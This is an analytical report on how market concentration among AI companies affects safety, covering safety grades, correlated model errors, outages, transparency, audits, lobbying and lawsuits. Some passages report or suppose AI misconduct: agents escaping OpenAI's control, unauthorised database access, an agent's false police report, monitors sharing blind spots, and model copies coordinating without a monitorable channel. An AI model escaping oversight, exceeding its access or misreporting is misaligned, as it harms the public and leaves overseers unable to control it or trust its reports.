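Whether independent or large companies do better depends on which companies are counted. The three American companies that began as startups, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, average 1.86, and Google DeepMind and Meta average 1.67, so the independents seem slightly ahead. But xAI is now part of SpaceX. If it counts as a branch of a large company, the independents' average rises to 2.47 and the large companies' average falls to 1.33. Adding the foreign companies and counting xAI as independent reverses the result, with Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba averaging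 1.40 and the other six averaging 1.21.

With nine companies, chance could easily produce differences like these. The three large ones rank third, fourth and sixth, and three companies picked at random would have the same combined rank or a lower one about 36% of the time. The index leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, so it includes only two Big Tech companies, Google and Meta, and Google's score is closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's. The lowest grades went to small companies as well as to xAI, so independence doesn't guarantee care.

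The index has other weaknesses. Companies decide what to disclose, and the institute can't check their claims, so a secretive company with good practices could score badly. The reviewers could also weigh indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. Small differences in score therefore mean little. The institute also grades OpenAI's 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in its tables and a C+ in its text.

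The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral either. It describes the index as a way to put reputational pressure on companies, because competition may reward profits over safety (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The panel included well-known critics of the industry as well as academics. These leanings probably make the grades harsher overall, but they wouldn't necessarily favour either type of company.

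Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Of the eight companies also graded in the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, Meta rose and three stayed the same. The chatbot market became less concentrated in early 2026, but the falling grades may not be a result of stronger competition, because the institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer. Its evidence also predates the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses.

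### What insiders and experts say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shared much of Coxon's concern about the future and estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but he judged current models to be low-risk.

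David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The company's pauses that summer give the reply some support. But Robinson would know better than most outsiders how OpenAI reached the decisions in those reports.

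Two resignations can't show how common these views are, and unhappy employees are more likely to speak publicly than contented ones. Both men left companies at the top of the index, perhaps partly because a company needs safety staff before any of them can resign in protest. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Counting resignations would therefore make the companies that hire the most safety researchers look the worst. Neither man's reported criticism shows how much of the trouble came from competition rather than, say, bad management.

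In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on the dangers of AI, including competition between AI companies. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those in their own field by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm.

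The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms worldwide. This is a lower bar than the irreversible disasters in the racing models, since the world would recover from losing $100 billion. Some of the experts' probabilities look alarming partly because the bar is lower.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue | Same chance with practical, cost-effective precautions |
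|---|---|---|---|
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | about 7% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | about 11% |

The experts were about equally worried about competition and concentration, and both were among the five most severe risks. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, at 12% to 22% for competition and 12% to 25% for concentration. Precautions lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe more for competition than for concentration, which suggests that the experts thought the risk from competition would be easier to reduce. However, different people may have rated the two risks, and the survey didn't specify the precautions, so they may have imagined different ones.

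Each expert also chose the three risks, out of all 24, that worried them most. Concentration of power came second, chosen by 23.5% of them, and competition wasn't in the top five. Experts outside the specialism may see a race among labs more as a cause of other harms, such as cyberattacks, than as a harm in itself.

The survey collected opinions about the future, before the events of 2026. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey is good evidence that many people who study AI risk take racing seriously, but it can't show whether a particular company has cut a test because of a rival.

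### The missing comparison

The policies are the strongest evidence that competition affects safety, because Anthropic gives its rivals' conduct as the reason for changing its policy. But a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for some other reason could also blame its competitors. Models became much more capable between 2025 and 2026, which made old promises harder to keep regardless of competition. New laws in the EU, California and New York also gave companies reasons to rewrite their frameworks.

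Nobody has observed the same labs with fewer rivals. If Google had never built a chatbot, OpenAI might have tested GPT-4o for six months, or it might still have tested it for one week because its customers had nowhere else to go. Nobody can tell which from the launch date, safety grades or staff resignations.

Comparing each lab with itself over time would be more informative. If companies published the start and end dates of their safety tests for every model, researchers could check whether tests got shorter just after a rival's launch and whether labs waited longer when they were ahead. Mythos would be one case supporting the second pattern. A few dozen more cases would give a rough measure of how much a close competitor shortens testing, but they wouldn't show how careful a lab would be if it had no competitors.

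## What happens when many services depend on the same models

A hospital that buys a tool built on a foundation model also gets that model's faults. If most hospitals buy tools built on the same model, they get the same faults at the same time, however careful the model's developer was. Computer scientists call this monoculture, after farms that plant a single crop and can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Having several AI companies to buy from reduces the danger only partly, because rival models make many of the same mistakes and often rely on the same infrastructure.

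### Ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI tool to pick out urgent scans, and each tool fails on 1% of days. Together, the hospitals lose their tools for about 36 hospital-days a year whether they bought from one company or ten, but the failures are more likely to fall on the same days if one company supplied them all.

| The ten hospitals use | Days with any failure | Three or more fail together | All ten fail together |
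|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tools | 35 a year | One day in 24 years | Practically never |
| Two independent tools, five hospitals each | 7 a year | 7 days a year | One day in 27 years |
| One shared tool | 3 or 4 a year | 3 or 4 days a year | 3 or 4 days a year |

If each of ten independent tools has a one in 100 chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all ten fail that day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. With one shared tool, the chance is one in 100.

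A shared tool results in fewer days with a failure, but each failure affects all ten hospitals at once, so none has staff to spare. When only one hospital's tool fails, that hospital can send urgent scans to its neighbours. If the hospitals can cover for at most two failures at a time, they would be overwhelmed about once in 24 years with independent tools and three or four times a year with a shared one.

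The shared tool may also be the best one available. If it fails on only 0.5% of days, the total number of failures halves, but all ten hospitals still lose it at the same time nearly twice a year. The region may therefore be worse off even though each hospital is right to buy the tool.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than either recruiter. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, their rankings are identical.

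They prove that, under fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms will choose the algorithm but would hire better people if both kept their recruiters. Here is an invented example with three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Both follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order.)

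| Choice | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Both firms use recruiters | 6.21 each |
| One firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 for that firm, 6.14 for the other |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 6.19 each |

Switching to the algorithm raises a firm's value from 6.21 to 6.41 if its rival has not switched, and from 6.14 to 6.19 if it has. So both firms switch, and each ends up with 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 it started with. Their combined value is highest when only one of them uses the algorithm.

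When two hiring firms use the same algorithm's ranking, the second to choose has to take the algorithm's next choice. If the algorithm wrongly ranked the best candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas a separate recruiter might have noticed her. Each firm also ignores the harm to its rival, because a more accurate competitor leaves weaker candidates behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

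The losses from sharing a hiring algorithm are usually small. In one example, sharing lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, sharing it is still worthwhile. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing for themselves always get at least half of the best possible total.

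That limit holds only if each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Otherwise, the loss can be arbitrarily large. A shared model that someone has hacked or fed false information could easily break this condition, so the proof is reassuring about normal operation but may not cover such attacks.

### How alike rival models' mistakes are

Buying from several companies would solve most of the problem if their models made unrelated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

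| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Effect of a shared developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | +2 points |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | +7 points |

Sharing a developer had a modest effect on how often two models made the same mistake. Pairs of more accurate models made the same mistake more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

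The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the similarity a little, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated models would agree more often than if they guessed at random. Kim and colleagues calculated the 60% only from questions that both models had got wrong, so it isn't the chance that one model fails when another does. How often both models are wrong at once matters most for the ten hospitals.

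Similar mistakes are also a problem for safety testing, because developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. A model that monitors another for dangerous behaviour could miss that behaviour if both have the same blind spots.

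Copies of the same model also often give the same answer when they are rewarded for differing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 AI models to do things like name a city, and rewarded them sometimes for matching another player's answer and sometimes for giving a different one. When rewarded for differing, two copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. When rewarded for matching, the copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%. Both gaps between AI and human pairs were smaller when the AI pair consisted of different models.

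Matching is dangerous if, for example, thousands of AI agents manage people's savings and all decide to sell at the same moment. It would also be worrying if a lab lost control of a model, because the model's copies might act together without communicating. Naming cities is very weak evidence about either case, but it shows that agents can coordinate with no channel between them to monitor.

### A simulated stock market

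Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested what correlated behaviour does to a whole market. They start from a formula for how much the average of many traders' errors varies:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's errors, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two traders' errors. As N grows, the first part shrinks towards zero but the second doesn't change. A big enough crowd cancels out independent errors, for which ρ is zero, but if ρ is positive, some error remains however many traders join.

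To estimate ρ, the correlation between models' errors, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the price and the true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. By the formula, averaging eight models reduces the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent. More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and sharing a developer made no significant difference.

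Another experiment simulated markets in one asset, each lasting 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market contained copies of one model (a version of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini) and "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, the market worked better with more of them, because the price stayed closer to the true value.

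In a second version, every model received eight comments each round claiming that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. The models traded in the right direction between 42% and 68% of the time, depending on the model, whereas they had always done so when the comments were neutral.

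The result is partly built into the experiment, since every trader read the same false comments, which also told it to trade on the lower value. A real market has many assets and some sceptical people. The finding about developers rests on seven models, and Kim and colleagues found a small effect with many more models. Ross and colleagues never mixed different companies' models in one market, so they can't show how much a mixture would have helped. The experiment is still good evidence that the same similarity among models can help on most days and be disastrous on a few.

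### Whether monoculture shuts people out

Much of the earlier worry about monoculture concerned individuals. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, raised the possibility that organisations using the same data and models would fail the same people, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. Kim and colleagues found some support for this in a simulation of 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random, though some of those rejected may have been unsuitable.

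Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture leaves more people out (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 result on hiring. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate the first firm rejects can be the next firm's top choice once the people ranked above her have taken other jobs. Kim and colleagues' own simulation of a full job market partly supports this view, since successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model.

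This is a good argument about jobs, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The number of hospitals whose tools can fail at the same time is not. Hedden and Raghavan say their argument should carry over to lending and college admissions, where the number of places is also roughly fixed, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. They answer the complaint about exclusion fairly well but hardly address the one about simultaneous failure.

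They also suggest combining many algorithms into one, such as by averaging their scores. In their simulations, a combined algorithm shared by every firm led to better hires than separate algorithms did. Combining tools would help the hospitals too. If three independent tools each misread 1% of scans, a majority vote among them would be wrong on about 0.03%. But if all ten hospitals use the same combined tool, a fault in the vote-counting software still stops all of them.

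Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning more persuasive. When everyone follows one algorithm, society is less likely to find out that a neglected option was better. Faults should also be harder to notice. If hospitals all use the same tool, they can't compare its results with another tool's and see that it has started missing tumours. But once somebody does notice, the supplier can fix the tool for every hospital at once.

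### Outages so far

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud computing centre in northern Virginia disrupted thousands of companies for about 15 hours. Amazon traced it to two automated processes that interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports. The outage affected the chatbot Perplexity and, in Britain, Lloyds Bank, Halifax and the tax authority's website.

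A month later, on 18 November, an oversized configuration file crashed much of the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects about a fifth of the world's websites. ChatGPT and Claude were both hard to reach for around three hours. OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have separate models, but a business that paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both.

OpenAI also caused an outage itself on 11 December 2024, when a new monitoring system overloaded its servers. ChatGPT and the API that other companies' products use were down for more than four hours. Earlier that year, on 4 June, Claude and Perplexity had trouble on the same day as ChatGPT, possibly because many ChatGPT users had switched to them at once. A rival service is a poor backup if it can't handle the demand when many users switch to it at the same time.

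A government can also cut off access to a model, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Any service that relied only on that model needed a replacement immediately.

All of these failures were obvious, and people recovered from the technical ones within a day. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes a kind that is harder to detect, silent degradation, in which a model keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. This can happen because the supplier has changed the model or because the customers have changed. A bank's lending model might misjudge a new group of borrowers for months while every monitoring screen shows it running normally. The excessively flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2025 was a failure of this kind, since ChatGPT kept working but gave worse answers to huge numbers of people at once.

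### Several companies, fewer independent models

If five of the ten hospitals buy from one company and five from another, the HHI is 5,000, half its value with a single supplier. The HHI is the same whether or not the two companies' tools tend to fail on the same days. Suppose each tool fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both tools fail on the same day about once in 27 years, affecting all ten hospitals. If the second tool fails on half of the days when the first one does, this happens on 0.5% of days, or nearly two days a year.

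Competition policy can increase the number of suppliers without making simultaneous failures much rarer. Labs train on much of the same public text, and some train on their rivals' answers. Several also use the same cloud companies, so concentration in the cloud market matters too. Nobody has shown which of these causes contributes most to the similar mistakes that different models make, and Ross and colleagues leave that question to future work.

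A customer can protect itself against some failures and not others.

| Precaution | If a supplier's servers fail | If models share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Second lab's model on the same cloud | Helps unless the cloud fails | Helps a little |
| Second lab's model on another cloud | Helps a lot | Helps a little |
| Own copy of an open-weight model | Helps a lot | No help if others run the same model |
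| Staff who can still do the work | Helps if there are enough of them | Helps if they notice the mistake |

With an open-weight model, no supplier can switch off or quietly change the copy that a hospital runs on its own computers. But if a thousand hospitals run the same model, an attacker who finds a way to make it fail can attack all of them the same way, and no company can repair every copy.

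Using a wider range of models can also make decisions worse. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best people when each used the newest model from one of several companies, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models. A hospital that chose a worse tool to be different from other hospitals would harm some patients every day to avoid a rare disaster. The harm would probably outweigh the benefit for that hospital, but the country might be better off overall if only some hospitals had to use a worse tool.

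### How British financial regulators treat shared suppliers

Banks have faced this problem with cloud computing for years. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. In July 2026 it named the first four (Stanciuc, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, 2026). The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the FCA, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" when thousands of firms share a supplier (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by HM Treasury*, 2026).

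The four companies that the Treasury designated as critical third parties must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*, 2026). Regulators can see only the important services that these companies sell to financial firms, and banks remain responsible for their own backups (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026). The EU has a similar system and had designated 19 suppliers by then. In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the British total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

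The first four providers designated under the UK's critical third parties regime were all cloud and technology companies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating both AI and cloud providers. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the July list but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as banks use more AI. Starting with the cloud was reasonable, because a cloud failure can stop payments today. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, about three quarters of financial firms used AI, but foundation models accounted for only about a sixth of the uses. That share has very likely grown since.

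The FCA has said it won't write special rules for AI, so the same rules apply as for any other technology. A bank must decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and show that it could stay within that limit in a severe crisis. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that a limit measured in hours offline would miss a model that is running but giving wrong answers, and that banks should also set a minimum accuracy below which they treat the model as failed. It adds that a plan to fall back on human staff won't work if the bank has since let those people go.

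Even a bank that did all this couldn't tell whether its competitors' models would make the same mistake at the same time, and testing the cloud companies' resilience wouldn't show this either. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already record different models' answers to the same questions, so with little extra work their operators could track how often the models get the same questions wrong.

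## How company size affects public oversight

Outsiders can hold a company to account if they can find out what it does, judge whether it is acting well, and impose consequences if it isn't. AI companies don't fully meet any of these conditions, and small ones are about as secretive as large ones. Size seems to matter more for consequences. A few big companies can influence the rules more easily than many small ones could, but they are also easier for states and campaigners to sue.

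### What companies disclose

The best measure of the first condition is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth a point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safety tests, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as whether the company reports misuse. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time.

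The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and not much above the 37 of 2023.

| Company | Score, 2025 | Change since 2024 | Sells mainly to businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 41 | −6 | No |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | No |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | No |
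| Alibaba | 26 | New | No |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | No |
| xAI | 14 | New | No |

Part of the fall in transparency scores comes from stricter marking, since 55 of the indicators are new and nine are unchanged. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted submitted a report on themselves in 2024, and 30% did in 2025. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to write one from public documents.

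The companies disclosed least about what goes into their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points in this area. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers. The index measures only how much a company discloses, so a company could score well by describing careless practices in detail.

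### Whether large companies disclose less

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have the most chatbot users outside China, average 40.7 points, the same as the other ten companies. The large technology companies (IBM, Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba) average 46, against 37 for the other eight, but this difference is not reliable, because without IBM the large companies' average drops to 34.

Whether a company sells mainly to businesses makes a much bigger difference. The four that do average 68, and the other nine average 29. A plausible reason is that a bank's lawyers can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers, while someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday can't. If that is right, a dominant company could become more secretive once its business customers had no other supplier to switch to, but nobody has tested this.

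Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* likewise says that individual companies' choices explain much more than industry-wide incentives do. The index is therefore fairly good evidence that size isn't the main cause of secrecy, but it can't show what a lab would disclose without rivals, because all 13 companies had them.

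### What METR saw and the public didn't

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published three reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its researchers saw much more than the public can, but only because Anthropic let them.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. They agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, including this criticism.

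In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers thought AI's help with the research explained most of the increase. They had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but have to take METR's word for what it implies.

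METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Anthropic's public sentence was probably accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speedup of 1.3 times.

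On 10 November, five days after METR published the second and third reviews, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models, not on anything it had observed. The reviews may have led Anthropic to make the announcement sooner, though it had already promised a report on where it stood.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

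Competition gives Anthropic a reason to hide its methods and a reason to invite outside reviewers. A monopolist would have only foreign labs to hide them from, so it could publish more with less risk of helping rivals. It would also have less need to impress anyone by inviting reviewers in. Some of the redactions seem justified in the present market, because helping every lab speed up is unlikely to make AI safer. But that doesn't justify withholding the redacted evidence from a government. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

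### Who can judge

Public oversight requires independent people who can understand the available information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Most outside assessments rely on public information. When developers share more, it is usually under individually negotiated contracts, and they can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessors publish.

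Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and auditors don't yet have the methods for the top two.

Auditors find it harder to stay independent when there are few companies to audit. An auditor that loses a client by offending it loses 2.5% of its market if there are 40 possible clients, but 25% if there are four. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but the companies give it free access to their models, which it also needs for its other research. There is no sign that this arrangement has softened METR's conclusions, and its criticism of Anthropic suggests it hasn't. An auditor that paid its staff out of clients' fees would be under more pressure to soften its conclusions.

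Independent experts are scarce as well. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. University researchers therefore mostly study models they couldn't afford to build, and need companies to give them access unless the weights are public.

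AI companies hire away experts who scrutinise them, even from the transparency index. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had already finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his work, so they seem to have handled the move properly. But such moves will continue while the companies pay much better than universities. This problem comes more from the industry's wealth than from its concentration, because fifty rich labs would hire experts away just as four do, and perhaps faster.

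Market concentration leaves fewer labs to compare. If one lab calls a safeguard impractical and a rival already uses it, a reviewer with no inside knowledge can see that something is wrong. The transparency index allows the same kind of comparison, since IBM's score of 95 makes it hard to argue that scoring above 50 is impossible. With a single lab, regulators would have only its own account of what was feasible.

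### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their regulator's rules in their own favour. They may do this by paying lobbyists, offering officials jobs, or being the only ones who understand the subject.

Regulatory capture gets easier as an industry gets more concentrated. Suppose a weak safety rule would save AI companies $1 billion and cost the public the same amount, and that lobbying for it would cost $100 million. With 40 equal companies, each would gain $25 million, so none would pay for the lobbying alone, and each would hope the others did. With four, each would gain $250 million, so any one of them would be willing to pay for all of it. The public's loss would be only $4 for each of 250 million adults, so very few people would write to their senator about it.

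Lobbying is more complicated in practice, partly because the companies want different things. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, much of it on subjects other than AI, while OpenAI spent under $2 million. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. This campaign network supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. If four companies fund opposite sides, the $250 million calculation no longer works, because some of their spending cancels out.

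The November 2026 elections went badly for supporters of light rules, as Democrats won control of Congress and many of them want to regulate AI. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety ones did well, though AI seemed to decide few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign spending evidently didn't secure a friendly Congress in a year when voters were turning against the president's party. That isn't strong evidence against regulatory capture, which usually concerns details that few voters hear about.

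A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress is a better example of how capture might happen. It would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that after the draft leaked, the critic Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger in some ways than the proposal it was based on, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

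Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including supporting California's AI safety law and delaying Mythos. Companies often draft bills, and legislators need their expertise. But a company has a conflict of interest when it helps write limits on the government's power to stop it, even if its intentions are good.

The Trump administration has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Regulatory capture could explain this, but so could fear of losing to China in AI, and it is hard to tell from outside which matters more.

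### Taking the companies to court

People can sue AI companies when regulators hold back. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new advanced models.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It opens with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which the plaintiffs say the company didn't discover until days later. It also lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

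According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits suing several AI companies call five practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that harm a whole community's health or enjoyment of its property (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

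To sue under this California law, private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case isn't far-fetched. Persuading a judge to halt a whole industry's research because of harm that mostly hasn't happened yet will be much harder.

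States have brought narrower cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They are seeking financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

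### Easier to find

These lawsuits support the main reply to worries about company size, that large, visible companies are easier to inspect, regulate and sue than hundreds of small ones. Four nonprofits could name most of the leading American developers in one complaint and file it in a court near several of their headquarters. If there had been 300 small developers, the nonprofits would have had to work out which ones mattered, and many of those developers would have gone bankrupt before paying a fine. Freely copied models are even harder to regulate, because a judge could order a developer to stop distributing its model's weights, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

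A few large companies are also easier to inspect than many small ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. A small nonprofit could not have done that for 300 labs. Apart from exceptions that METR noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

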